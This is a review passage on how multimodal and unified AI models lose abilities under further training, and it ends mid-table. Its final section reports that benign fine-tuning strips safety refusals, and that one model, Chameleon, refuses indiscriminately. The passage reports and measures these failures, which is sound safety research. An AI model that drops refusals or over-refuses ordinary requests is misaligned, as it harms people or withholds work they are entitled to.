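Pictures may improve results on a text test of common sense by conveying some of the knowledge it tests. Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 60 questions that a LLaVA model answered correctly and its language model got wrong. They judged that a picture could convey the relevant knowledge in 60% of cases, such as the name for a statue that shoots water. This is suggestive, but they didn't report how often the same is true of the other questions in the benchmark. The improvement could also come from practice, since the LLaVA 1.5 data includes 66,000 examples from A-OKVQA, a collection of common-sense questions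 about pictures, many with answers to choose from.

The losses in Mistral were easy to reverse. Ratzlaff and colleagues merged a little of the original Mistral into the LLaVA weights, with no further training. At a merging weight of 0.05, the GSM8K score rose from 32.8% to 40.0%, slightly above Mistral's own. Like other repairs that restore old weights, this doesn't prove that the ability had survived. But the same merge also raised the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, from 40.6 to 66.3. Mistral had never been trained on images, so it could hardly have supplied the missing visual knowledge. The merge probably improved how the model reasoned about images or how it gave its answers. Larger merging weights harmed vision. At 0.5, accuracy on another set of image questions fell from 55% to 14%.

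### Remedies that depend on the order of training

Srivastava and colleagues say they tested five methods, but one is the unmodified LLaVA recipe, which leaves four remedies. They tried three of these on the full mixture of image data. The first was LoRA. The second, soft targets, moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the other tokens, so training pushes less hard towards one exact answer. The third, mSGM, combines the two. The table shows the results for the smallest Pythia model as an average that gives the most weight to the weakest benchmark.

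| Training | Language | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Unmodified LLaVA recipe | 24.8 | 5.3 |
| LoRA | 30.9 | 2.4 |
| mSGM | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Soft targets | 29.8 | 10.6 |

Training with LoRA preserved the most language ability, but the model learned the least about images. Soft targets preserved almost as much and doubled the image score. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, soft targets raised the Lambada score by about 8 points over the unmodified recipe, with almost no loss in vision performance.

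The ranking changed when the same kinds of data arrived one after another. Srivastava and colleagues taught a 410-million-weight Pythia model to follow instructions about images, then to answer questions about photographs, to read text in pictures and finally to handle references to particular objects. Soft targets now did worst. After the photograph questions, the model trained with them scored 0.2 on that task and had lost 14.7 points of language ability, compared with 12.2 points for ordinary training. At the end of the sequence, mSGM combined with rehearsal, which mixed in 1% of the data from each earlier task, gave the best result. It had lost 2.8 points, compared with 7.7 for both ordinary training and rehearsal without mSGM. Rehearsal covered only the earlier image tasks, however, because the researchers did not have Pythia's original training text.

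Under ordinary training, the loss in language ability rose and then fell. It was 0.6 points after the instructions, 12.2 after the photograph questions and 5.0 after the reading task, so more than half of the largest loss disappeared after training on more image data. A similar recovery followed the counting task. A temporary change in how the model answers therefore likely explains part of the loss.

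### A text-only twin for Qwen3-Omni

The studies of LLaVA compare a model with its own ancestor, so they can't separate the effect of images from that of any further training. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, from September 2025, comes closer. Alibaba's Qwen team compared three base models of the same size, each with 30 billion weights of which 3 billion are active for any one token. One took in text only, one was a vision-language model, and the "omni" model took in text, images, video and sound. These are the results on text:

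| Benchmark | Text-only | Omni | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.24 | 81.69 | +0.45 |
| MMLU-Redux | 80.17 | 80.60 | +0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.81 | 61.57 | −0.24 |
| SuperGPQA | 38.24 | 40.14 | +1.90 |
| BBH | 83.79 | 83.53 | −0.26 |
| GSM8K | 90.83 | 91.36 | +0.53 |
| MATH | 60.84 | 60.42 | −0.42 |
| EvalPlus | 69.70 | 73.96 | +4.26 |
| MultiPL-E | 65.75 | 64.79 | −0.96 |
| MBPP | 72.60 | 72.60 | 0.00 |
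| CRUX-O | 66.94 | 69.06 | +2.12 |
| MGSM | 78.75 | 79.93 | +1.18 |
| INCLUDE | 65.17 | 64.73 | −0.44 |

The omni model scored higher on seven benchmarks and lower on five, and its largest deficit was less than a point. Its largest gain was four points on the programming test EvalPlus, but this could be chance because EvalPlus contains only a few hundred problems. The Qwen team reports no measurable gain in language ability from the added modalities. The omni model beat the vision-language model on nine of 12 image and video benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

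This comparison is strong evidence that adding modalities doesn't have to harm language. But it covers only one size of model, because cost ruled out wider experiments. The Qwen team published no text scores for the vision-language model, so readers can't separate the effects of images and sound on language. The benchmarks measure the capabilities of base models, so they don't show whether an assistant would keep its refusals or its usual style. The comparison is also between two models trained in parallel, rather than one finished model before and after modalities were added.

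The Qwen team states that all three models used exactly matched training compute, but also that the omni model trained on the same text and images as the other two, for the same effective number of passes, with audio and audio-visual data added. These statements can't both be true of total compute, because running more data through a network of the same size takes more computation. The team probably means that compute matched within each modality and that the omni model used extra compute for sound.

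Text made up about a quarter of the tokens in the main multimodal stage of the released Qwen3-Omni. If the comparison used a similar mixture, the omni model processed about four times as many tokens in that stage as its text-only twin. On this reading, the experiment shows that a model can train on a lot of other data without losing what it learns from a given amount of text. Like *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, it doesn't show how much language ability a model would lose if other data replaced some of its text.

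### The finished models

The gap between the text-only and omni models widens after pretraining. The Qwen team also tested the finished omni assistants against text-only assistants of the same size, in one version that answers directly and another that reasons first. Across both versions, the omni model scored lower in 21 of 23 text comparisons. The average deficit was about 3.5 points.

Some of the differences were much larger. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the omni model that answers directly scored 76.0, while its text-only counterpart scored 90.0. The reasoning version scored 73.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 11.3 points below its counterpart, and 63.2 on a test of using software tools, 9.2 points below. Both omni versions were almost four points worse at following precise instructions. The omni versions scored higher in only two cases. The direct version gained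 3.7 points on AIME, which has just 30 problems, and the reasoning version gained half a point on a writing test.

The Qwen team nevertheless describes the finished models as on par with their text-only counterparts. The deficit may have nothing to do with sound or images, because the team matched the pretraining of the two lines but there is no sign that it matched their post-training. The omni assistants' post-training had to cover conversations about images and sound as well as text, and it may have used different teachers or less text. Whatever the cause, users choosing between the finished models still face the difference. Parity between base models therefore does not guarantee parity between the assistants built on them.

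### Better reasoning, weaker perception

A model can also lose some of its ability to see and hear as it becomes better at reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni scored higher than the direct version on a test of mathematics with diagrams (62.9 against 56.3) and on a broad test of spoken conversation (88.8 against 85.5). But it was worse at transcribing speech. Its word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it gets wrong, was 2.22 against 1.22 on clear recordings of English audiobooks, and averaged 8.63 against 5.33 across 19 languages. It was also less accurate at identifying music genres (89% against 93%).

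The Qwen team suggests that long reasoning doesn't help with tasks that are mainly perception and may lead the model to invent things. The problem could be the model's tendency to reason at length, in which case it would hear just as well if it answered at once. It could also be damage to the weights that process sound. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the versions differ both in training and in whether they reason before answering. Post-training for both versions also included images and sound, so the comparison doesn't show what text-only training would do to perception.

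### Timing, text and trained weights

The cases with large losses differ from those with none in several ways. The smallest PaLM-E started as a finished language model, and all its weights were then trained on data with almost no plain text. Qwen3-Omni's training included far more text, but it was also a newer and larger model with different data. Comparisons within a single study are a better guide to which differences matter.

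The evidence is clearest on how the choice of weights to train affects language ability. Freezing PaLM preserved all of its text ability, and training the smallest Pythia with LoRA preserved most of it, but both methods limited what the models learned about images. One training stage for earlier Qwen models also froze the language model, and updated only the image or audio encoder and its adapter. The Qwen team dropped this stage for Qwen3-Omni, arguing that the encoder may learn to compensate for the frozen model's limitations and become worse at perceiving.

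There is also good reason to keep text in the training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on the kind of data the model first learned from, and found that also constraining the model on such data during training greatly reduces it. Most of those experiments used text-only models with at most 46 million weights, but the multimodal results fit this explanation. Text was 0.5% of the mixture for PaLM-E, roughly 6% of the examples in LLaVA 1.5 and about 25% of the tokens for Qwen3-Omni, and the worst losses were smaller where the share of text was larger. In the Pythia sequence, the model lost 0.6 points of language ability in the first stage, which included text conversations, and the loss reached 12.2 points in the next, which used questions about photographs and had no such text. But the tasks changed along with the amount of text, so even this isn't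 a controlled test.

The timing of when modalities are added is the hardest factor to judge. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, a January 2026 report from the Korean company NAVER, argues that adding modalities to a finished language model often causes forgetting and that joint training is needed. Yet NAVER's model began with text alone. The developers then added image and sound tokens to its vocabulary and trained only the new embeddings. Next they trained all the model's parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, a fifth of them text. For the first trillion, they halved the weight of image tokens in the loss. Text made up 12% of the data in a later stage and half at the start of post-training.

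NAVER's finished model scored 75.7 on MMLU and 87.3 on GSM8K, compared with 71.6 and 87.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model of similar size. So a model that learns text first can still be competitive on text after other modalities are added. But NAVER doesn't compare these scores with those of its own text-only checkpoint, so they don't show how much language ability the model kept.

The Qwen team credits its parity result to mixing the modalities early in pretraining. But it also says it started Qwen3-Omni's language model from the weights of Qwen3, which had already learned from text, so it isn't clear how early the mixing began. Testing the explanation directly would require training two models on identical data, one with the modalities mixed throughout and one with images and sound held back until the end, but the team reports only the mixed model.

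## Later fine-tuning of a model that is already unified

A company that adopts a unified model will often train it further, perhaps to draw in a house style or to answer questions about medical scans. This carries a risk that single-purpose models don't have. An image generator produces only pictures, so any damage shows up in them. A unified model uses the same weights to produce both pictures and text, and the loss for an image run usually doesn't measure text output. Training can therefore ruin the model's writing while the loss looks normal.

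### Three runs in a row

Colasurdo and colleagues measured this risk on the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, using LoRA. They chose training material that the model handled poorly, because finding no damage means little if training barely had to change the model. They judged the difficulty of each kind of text by the model's perplexity on it relative to ordinary English, which was 4.0 for poetry, 2.3 for Welsh and 1.2 for medical abstracts. For images, they used an anime style and black-and-white line sketches.

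A single fine-tuning run seemed to leave the model's other abilities intact. Training on Welsh Wikipedia greatly improved its Welsh, while its scores stayed within noise on MMLU, on POPE (which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture) and on MME, a broad test of image understanding. The pictures it generated from English prompts also hardly changed. The other four fine-tuning targets gave similar results. Line sketches came closest to an exception, with MME falling from 1,785 to 1,713, which could still be noise.

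Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, so Colasurdo and colleagues did three runs in sequence, each of which continued to train the adapter from the previous run. One sequence was Welsh, anime style, then medicine, and the other was medicine, anime style, then Welsh. In the table, lower perplexity is better, and MME uses a smaller set of questions than before.

| Training so far | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | English perplexity | MMLU | POPE | MME |
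|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1% | 87.5% | 1,130 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7% | 87.0% | 1,131 |
| Welsh, anime | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 47.2% | 87.3% | 1,119 |
| Welsh, anime, medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.7% | 87.3% | 1,101 |
| Medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 48.1% | 86.8% | 1,123 |
| Medicine, anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0% | 81.9% | 968 |
| Medicine, anime, Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 46.5% | 87.3% | 1,136 |

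After image training, English perplexity was 17 times the initial model's when the model had learned Welsh first, and 142 times when it had learned medicine first. Perplexity rose even more on the text the model had just learned. The same kind of image training barely changed English perplexity when it started from the initial model.

In practice the model could no longer write. Given the start of a sentence about the most important scientific discovery of the twentieth century, the Welsh-first version produced only blank space. It assigned 84% probability to a line break, whereas the initial model had assigned 36% to the correct word. The Welsh-first version still drew in the anime style about as well as a model trained on that style alone.

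This barely affected the MMLU score, which fell from 47.7% to 47.2% in the Welsh-first order, probably because the test compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers. A model can still rank the right answer above the wrong ones even when it gives nearly all its probability to a line break, so this kind of test needs to be paired with a test of free writing.

The third run brought ordinary English back in both orders. In the medicine-first order, that run used Welsh articles, which teach a model very little English, so the English ability must have survived in the frozen weights while the adapter kept the model from using it. What the model had learned in the first run did not come back as fully. In the Welsh-first order, Welsh ended at 40.8, as if the Welsh run had never happened. In the medicine-first order, medicine ended at 10.9, which is better than the 12.1 that Welsh training alone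 produces but still much worse than 8.7, so only some of the medical training remained.

Most of these figures come from a single random seed. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated only the image runs, with a different data order and starting adapter, and English perplexity reached 270 and 1,679 instead of 230 and 1,950. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the finding that single runs are safe has not been checked in this way. No chain had two text runs in a row, so it isn't clear whether the model would have kept its Welsh if a medical run had directly followed the Welsh one.

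### An output with nothing to hold it in place

Colasurdo and colleagues trace the collapse to the training objective. Their loss for an image run has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{image}}D_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{text}}D_{\text{text}}$$

where each *D* is the KL divergence of one kind of output from the initial model's. In the runs that did the damage, λ<sub>image</sub> was 0.5 and λ<sub>text</sub> was zero. So those runs did have an anchor, but only on the output they were training. Nothing in the loss depended on what happened to the text output.

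Cutting the learning rate to a fifth didn't solve the problem. Welsh perplexity rose to 669 instead of 4,634, still 16 times the initial model's, and the pictures ended no closer to the anime style than before the run. The text anchor described earlier, with λ<sub>text</sub> set to 1, did work for English, although the text term was about 300 times smaller than the image loss. A term that small could be enough because no other part of the loss acted on the text output.

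The anchor couldn't preserve the Welsh that the initial Janus-Pro lacked. Anchoring to the model as it stood after the Welsh run might have saved more, but Colasurdo and colleagues didn't try it. They also computed the anchor on text from WikiText, the same collection they used to measure English perplexity, so the result doesn't show how well the anchor would protect other behaviour, such as computer code or refusals.

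The missing text term explains how the damage was possible, but not why it appeared only in the second run, because the text output was just as unconstrained when image training started from the initial model. The reason may be that the second run reused the adapter. A fresh adapter starts with a correction of zero, whereas the image run in each chain changed matrices that were already shaping the model's text. Colasurdo and colleagues note that merging each adapter into the main weights before the next run would help test this. In the meantime, a developer who needs several skills one at a time could train a separate adapter for each from the initial model and switch between them.

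### Four models with different amounts of sharing

Janus-Pro uses the same transformer to understand and generate images, but a separate image encoder for each. Wang and colleagues ranked four unified models by how much understanding and generation share, and tested whether models with less sharing also degrade less. They used LoRA to train each model on seven understanding tasks in sequence, starting with captioning and moving on to finance, science, medicine, satellite images, driving and reading text in pictures. For generation, they taught each model 19 specific visual concepts one after another, using six to ten images for each.

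The table shows the losses from each kind of training. Understanding losses are averages, in percentage points. Image losses are in points out of 100 on Q-Align, which automatically scores how well a picture fits its description. The last column gives the Q-Align score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the first of the 19 concepts before and after the model learned the other 18.

| Model | Understanding lost to image training | Ordinary images lost to understanding training | Personalised images lost to understanding training | First concept |
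|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 3.6 | 5.8 | 16.5 | 0.46 → 0.06 |
| Omni-Diffusion | 2.4 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.33 → 0.05 |
| Janus-Pro | about 0 | about 0 | 4.5 | 0.58 → 0.06 |
| BAGEL | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.81 → 0.09 |

The losses that training on one task causes in the other follow the ranking, but BAGEL's loss in question answering was guaranteed to be zero, because its image training changed only attention weights that it never uses to answer questions. Understanding training could still affect BAGEL's image generation, because its text weights process every image prompt. The measured effect was tiny when the concepts were stored in the generation weights. When Wang and colleagues stored them as learned prompts instead, later understanding training reduced the generated images' similarity to the reference images by 0.038.

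Janus-Pro is the more informative case. Its image training changed the shared transformer, with about as many trainable weights as Chameleon's (37 million against 40 million), yet its understanding hardly declined. This may be because its separate encoders give the shared weights quite different inputs for understanding and generation, so a change that suits one may have little effect on the other.

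Four models are too few to settle the matter, since they also differ in their data and earlier training. Wang and colleagues chose the best settings for each model separately, and the learning rate they used for Janus-Pro on understanding tasks was ten times the one they used for BAGEL. Average forgetting on those tasks was 10.1 points for Janus-Pro and 4.7 for BAGEL. The Welsh experiment showed that the learning rate alone can make the damage several times larger or smaller.

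The first concept's score fell by 84% to 90% because all 19 concepts were trained into one adapter and the later ones overwrote the first. The other modality played no part. The loss occurred even in BAGEL, which separates the modalities, because that separation protects image generation from training on question answering but not from training on further image concepts. Measured by similarity to the reference images, the loss was 36% to 69%.

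Learned prompts avoid this kind of overwriting because the model's weights stay frozen and each concept has its own 16-token prompt. They worked slightly better than weight training for BAGEL and Omni-Diffusion and slightly worse for the other two models.

### Do the newest abilities go first?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models first forget what they gained in post-training, while abilities from pretraining stay stable. By "post-training" they mean their own fine-tuning. Part of their evidence is that the tasks with the largest gains later had the largest losses. Janus-Pro lost 17.3 points on a task where it had gained 45.8, and 0.1 points on one where it had gained 1.6. This pattern is partly expected, because a gain of 1.6 points leaves little new ability to lose.

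The collapse of the first concept isn't a fair comparison either, because 18 rounds of very similar training caused it. A better test compares how the same understanding training affected different pictures. Chameleon's score fell by about 40% for personalised pictures and about 7% for ordinary ones. That supports the claim, although the personalised figure averages only three concepts.

Other results from the same study don't fit so well. Before any of this training, Janus-Pro scored 84.8% on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test about images. After the captioning task it scored 17.5%, less than guessing would normally give, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Later tasks, which used questions, brought it back close to its best score. But on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, its score fell from 32.2% before the fine-tuning to 15.7% by the end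 of the sequence.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer counterexample in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*. They taught BAGEL to draw eight objects with invented names. After ordinary image training, an automatic check matched 92% of its pictures to the right object. But the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, fell from 0.68 to 0.40, a loss of 41%. It could often still draw one ordinary object, but it was much worse at putting two in the same picture or placing them correctly. This loss came after 960 training steps, while a recipe with only 160 steps of image training lowered the score by 0.1%.

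Together with the chains on Janus-Pro, these results suggest only that new abilities are less likely than old ones to come back once lost. All these experiments used LoRA, which left the original weights intact, so an old ability could return once the adapter changed. A new ability existed only in the adapter. Full fine-tuning would change the original weights and remove that protection, so the difference might shrink or disappear.

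### Separate weights and anchors compared

Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025), in *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*, had already found damage in both directions in Chameleon. Their remedy, MoDE, combines separate weights with an anchor. They start from what a small training step on text does to the image loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{text}}\cdot g_{\text{image}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{\text{text}}^{\top}H\,g_{\text{text}}$$

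Here η is the learning rate, the *g*s are the two gradients, and *H* describes the curvature of the image loss. If the gradients conflict, the first term is positive and the image loss rises. If the two losses depend on different weights, that term is zero.

MoDE therefore sends text tokens through a group of small text adapters and image tokens through a separate adapter. Wei and colleagues present this as proof that the first term disappears, but the condition holds only approximately. An image prompt is text, so it passes through the text adapters and affects the picture through attention. Wei and colleagues also train the image adapter on text answers, because the questions contain pictures. The anchor limits the resulting damage by keeping the image adapter's predictions on sample images close to the initial model's.

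Chameleon was trained on five understanding tasks in sequence and then tested on both understanding and image generation. In the table, prompt match is the similarity between a picture and its prompt. FID measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | Prompt match | FID | Understanding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 52.1 | 22.5% |
| One shared LoRA | 0.216 | 56.1 | 28.4% |
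| Separate text and image LoRAs | 0.225 | 54.7 | 30.6% |
| One shared LoRA with an anchor | 0.248 | 52.8 | 30.8% |
| MoDE's text adapters only | 0.258 | 51.3 | 33.0% |
| MoDE without the anchor | 0.236 | 54.6 | 33.1% |
| MoDE | 0.246 | 53.7 | 33.5% |

For an ordinary LoRA, the anchor alone protected image generation better than separation alone, although the anchored result comes from a single run. This agrees with the text anchor's effect on Janus-Pro. Training only the text adapters, the simplest part of MoDE, preserved image generation almost perfectly, and accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than with the full method.

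However, the anchor lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 30.1% when Wei and colleagues added it to another method, which used a mixture of adapters shared by both modalities. The model needed its image tokens to answer the new questions, so holding its image predictions in place probably also limited what it could learn. On Janus-Pro, by contrast, the new drawing task didn't use the anchored text output.

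Wei and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, training on image generation and measuring understanding. Ordinary LoRA training cut Chameleon's accuracy at reading text in pictures from 23.5% to 12.3%, and its accuracy at naming objects from 16.5% to zero. With MoDE, both stayed at their original levels. So a single image run can damage a model that shares everything across modalities, even though such a run left Janus-Pro unharmed. MoDE did much less to prevent forgetting among tasks of the same kind. Over the five understanding tasks, accuracy at naming objects reached 80.7% and then fell to 14.7% as the model trained on later tasks.

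### The price of separation

The connections that let one job damage another can also let it help. Wang and colleagues warn that full separation gives up this benefit, but they don't measure it. Qiu and colleagues measure it by teaching BAGEL new objects through one job and testing it on the other. After learning only to name 56 invented objects, BAGEL drew them recognisably 36% of the time, up from 4%.

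They then moved more and more of the trainable weights from the part of BAGEL that both jobs use to the part reserved for generation, keeping the total number of trainable weights fixed. The model still named every object correctly, but it had learned the names in a form that was less useful for drawing, and its transfer score fell from 0.531 to 0.242.

Sharing more weights doesn't guarantee more transfer, though. In another comparison, Qiu and colleagues found that both tasks used 87% of the weights in a small Janus-Pro and only 50% in BAGEL, yet BAGEL transferred nearly twice as much in each direction. Colasurdo and colleagues found almost no transfer in the larger Janus-Pro, where training on Welsh closed only 3% of the gap between pictures drawn from Welsh prompts and those drawn from English prompts.

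The effect also depends on which weights are separate. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, trained small models from scratch on text and images and compared them with models trained on one modality. Sharing all weights made both text and image prediction worse than in the single-modality models. Sharing attention but separating the feed-forward networks improved both, and separating every part neither helped nor harmed either one. The comparison used deliberately simplified data and one random seed. It also concerns initial training, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning a finished model.

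*MODUS* (2026) reports that separating only the outputs can hurt performance. It compares two versions of BAGEL after further training. One produces every kind of output as part of a single sequence, and the other has a small separate output module for each kind. They scored almost the same on MMMU (51.1 and 50.4), but the error in estimating surface orientation was 19.9 for the unified version and 50.8 for the version with separate modules. Lost transfer could explain the difference, but the small modules may also simply have been worse at the task.

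Qiu and colleagues suggest a way to keep the shared weights and still avoid most of the damage. They trained BAGEL so that each new object's name produced nearly the same internal state, halfway through the network, as pictures of the object did, rather than training it to draw the object. The model could then draw 81% of the objects recognisably, compared with 65% after ordinary image training that took about as long, and its general drawing ability fell by only 0.1%. It could also pick the right name from a list of four about 90% of the time, but it did no better than chance when it had to come up with the name without a list.

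## Whether refusals and other safety behaviour survive

A model can lose its disposition to refuse harmful requests while keeping most of what it knows, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using models that are now obsolete. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses scored 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, 31.8% did.

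Other harmless datasets weakened refusals too, including the image-instruction data used to train LLaVA. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected subjects. Adding 250 examples of safe responses to Alpaca limited the rise to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

### Why refusals are easier to lose than knowledge

Developers teach a model most of its refusals in post-training, after it has learned language and facts, and they spend far less training on refusals. Olmo 3's post-training took about a fifth as long as its pretraining, and refusals are only one of the things a model learns in that phase.

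Later task data also protect knowledge better than they protect refusals. An answer to a cooking question uses grammar and facts from pretraining, so some damage to them raises the loss when the model trains on such answers. But ordinary task data contain few harmful requests, so the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing them. Every example also shows a request followed by help, which may teach the model to help with everything. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier work that found the effects of safety training concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A small change in the probabilities of those tokens could turn a refusal into an answer.

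Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured losses in both refusals and knowledge in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained all the weights of two assistants on 100 Alpaca examples and tested them on harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe responses rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama therefore lost 74% of its safe responses and 31% of its margin over guessing on MMLU, while Qwen lost 61% and 9%, so refusals were more fragile than knowledge in both models.

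Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of safety training. Before the harmless training, they gave copies of each model extra refusal training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Both amounts reduced unsafe responses to zero. After the harmless training, the copies given about 10,000 examples responded unsafely less often than those given 256 in all four comparisons (two models and two harmless datasets), by 5 to 26 percentage points, but they still responded unsafely to between 60% and 68% of the requests. The small amount of safety training therefore explains only part of the fragility.

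### How Uni-SafeBench tests unified models

The main evidence on unified models comes from Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. Peng and colleagues introduced it and used it to test 16 models: two language models, three vision-language models and 11 unified models. Some models can't do every task, so their overall scores cover fewer requests.

An automated judge built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B checks each response twice, and a response counts as safe only if it passes both checks. The first check summarises the harmful aim of the request and uses that summary to label the response safe, unsafe or a refusal. For example, an instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless alone but may be dangerous if the request concerned high-voltage equipment. The second check judges the response without the request, since a graphic picture of wounds,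 for instance, may be unsafe even if the request was innocent.

Three experts labelled responses from all seven tasks. The table shows how often the automated judge agreed with them.

| Task | Requests | Agreement in context | Agreement on output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 630 | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Drawing from a description | 390 | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Editing an image | 229 | 93.0% | 79.9% |
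| Harmful question, harmful image | 455 | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Harmless question, harmful image | 467 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Harmful question, harmless image | 454 | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Question and image harmful only together | 314 | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| All tasks | 2,939 | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The judge agreed with people least on edited images judged alone, because a small edit can be hard to recognise as harmful without the request. It disagreed with people on 163 responses judged in context and 185 judged on the output alone, and only 55 responses appear in both groups. This small overlap shows that the judge makes different mistakes in the two assessments. Peng and colleagues take it as evidence that the assessments capture different risks, but it doesn't show that, because the figures don't count unsafe responses.

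Replacing the judge with a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, raised the share of responses judged unsafe in context from 23.3% to 31.2%. The increase was mainly in tasks with images. The share rose from 31.4% to 42.0% for harmful questions about harmful images, but barely changed for text requests (21.7% to 22.2%). The absolute levels in the image tasks therefore depend on the choice of judge much more than the text results do. The larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. On harmful questions about harmful images, the smaller judge's ratings matched those of the human experts 90% of the time and those of the larger judge only 82% of the time.

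### Lost refusals and lost knowledge

Peng and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point of BAGEL, Show-o2 and Tar-7B, which converts images into tokens designed to align with text. On the 630 text requests, the safe rate was 98.1% for Qwen, 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for BAGEL. They conclude that current ways of unifying a model don't reliably preserve the safety training of the underlying language model. These results support that conclusion if their list of starting points is right.

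The results don't show that image generation caused the loss, or that safety falls along with general ability. The table also includes each model's MMLU score and a vision-language model from the same family that doesn't produce images.

| Model | Produces images | Safe responses to text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 98.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | No | 98.7% | 53.3% |
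| Show-o2 | Yes | 89.4% | 49.9% |
| BAGEL | Yes | 51.4% | 66.7% |

Relative to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Show-o2 lost 24 points on MMLU and 9 on safety, while BAGEL lost 7 on MMLU and 47 on safety. The model that lost more knowledge lost less safety, which is evidence against one general kind of damage causing both losses. Show-o2 also refused explicitly 51.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its safe responses aren't just the failed answers of a weaker model.

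Safety training predicts how safely the models respond to text requests better than unification does. Peng and colleagues mark five of the open models as safety-trained, and all five responded safely to more than 91% of the text requests. The other nine open models they tested on text all scored below 90%. The safety-trained models include Chameleon, which is unified and scored 99.8%, while the lower-scoring models include the base version of DeepSeek-VL, which isn't unified. Janus-Pro also scored below 90%, but its gap from the chat models doesn't necessarily mean it lost safety behaviour, since it started from a model without their safety training. BAGEL, Tar-7B and Show-o2 may have inherited refusals from Qwen and then lost some because their developers didn't renew the safety training. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

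Despite its high safety score, Chameleon scored only 24.5% on MMBench, about what guessing would produce, which Peng and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate refusal. Its image generation was also unavailable during the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image handled all seven tasks and responded safely 87.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Tar-7B and 53.1% for BAGEL. This shows that a unified product can be both useful and fairly safe, but a closed product may have separate filters around it, so its score doesn't show how safely the model would behave without them.

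The open models seldom had a way to refuse when asked to generate or edit a picture. Seven of them, including Janus-Pro, Show-o2 and BAGEL, never explicitly refused to draw something harmful, so a safe result meant only that the picture turned out harmless. BAGEL's pictures were safe for 82% of the requests that threatened someone's privacy, but Peng and colleagues note that it may be unable to draw recognisable people. These scores show a real risk in the finished models, but they don't show a loss of safety behaviour from the initial language models, which couldn't draw.

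### The first token of a reply

To investigate why safety fell, Peng and colleagues looked at how three models begin their replies to the 630 text requests. They recorded the probability of each possible first token and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$$

Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. They also added up the probabilities of tokens typical of a safe reply and calculated a "refusal margin", which is positive when those tokens score higher than the alternatives.

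| Model | Entropy | Probability of top token | Total for refusal tokens | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 97.1% | 94.2% | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 85.7% | 17.3% | −6.4 |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 28.7% | 0.002% | −11.9 |

The order matches the models' safe rates. Poor vision can't explain the difference, because the requests contain no images. Peng and colleagues suggest that unification increases the tension between a precise safe response and the variety that generation requires.

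However, these probabilities only loosely match what the models went on to write. BAGEL gave almost no probability to the refusal tokens, yet more than half of its responses were safe. Qwen gave them 94%, but the judge labelled only 27% of its responses explicit refusals. Some of the difference between the models may therefore be in how they open a reply rather than whether they help. High entropy isn't evidence of lost safety either, because the probability could be spread over several possible refusals. The refusal total and margin are more relevant, but three models are too few to show that unification itself lowered them.

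### Text tests can miss part of the loss

A unified model may respond differently to a harmful request when a picture comes with it. The table compares safe response rates on three Uni-SafeBench tasks.

| Model | Harmful text only | Harmful question, harmless image | Harmless question, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
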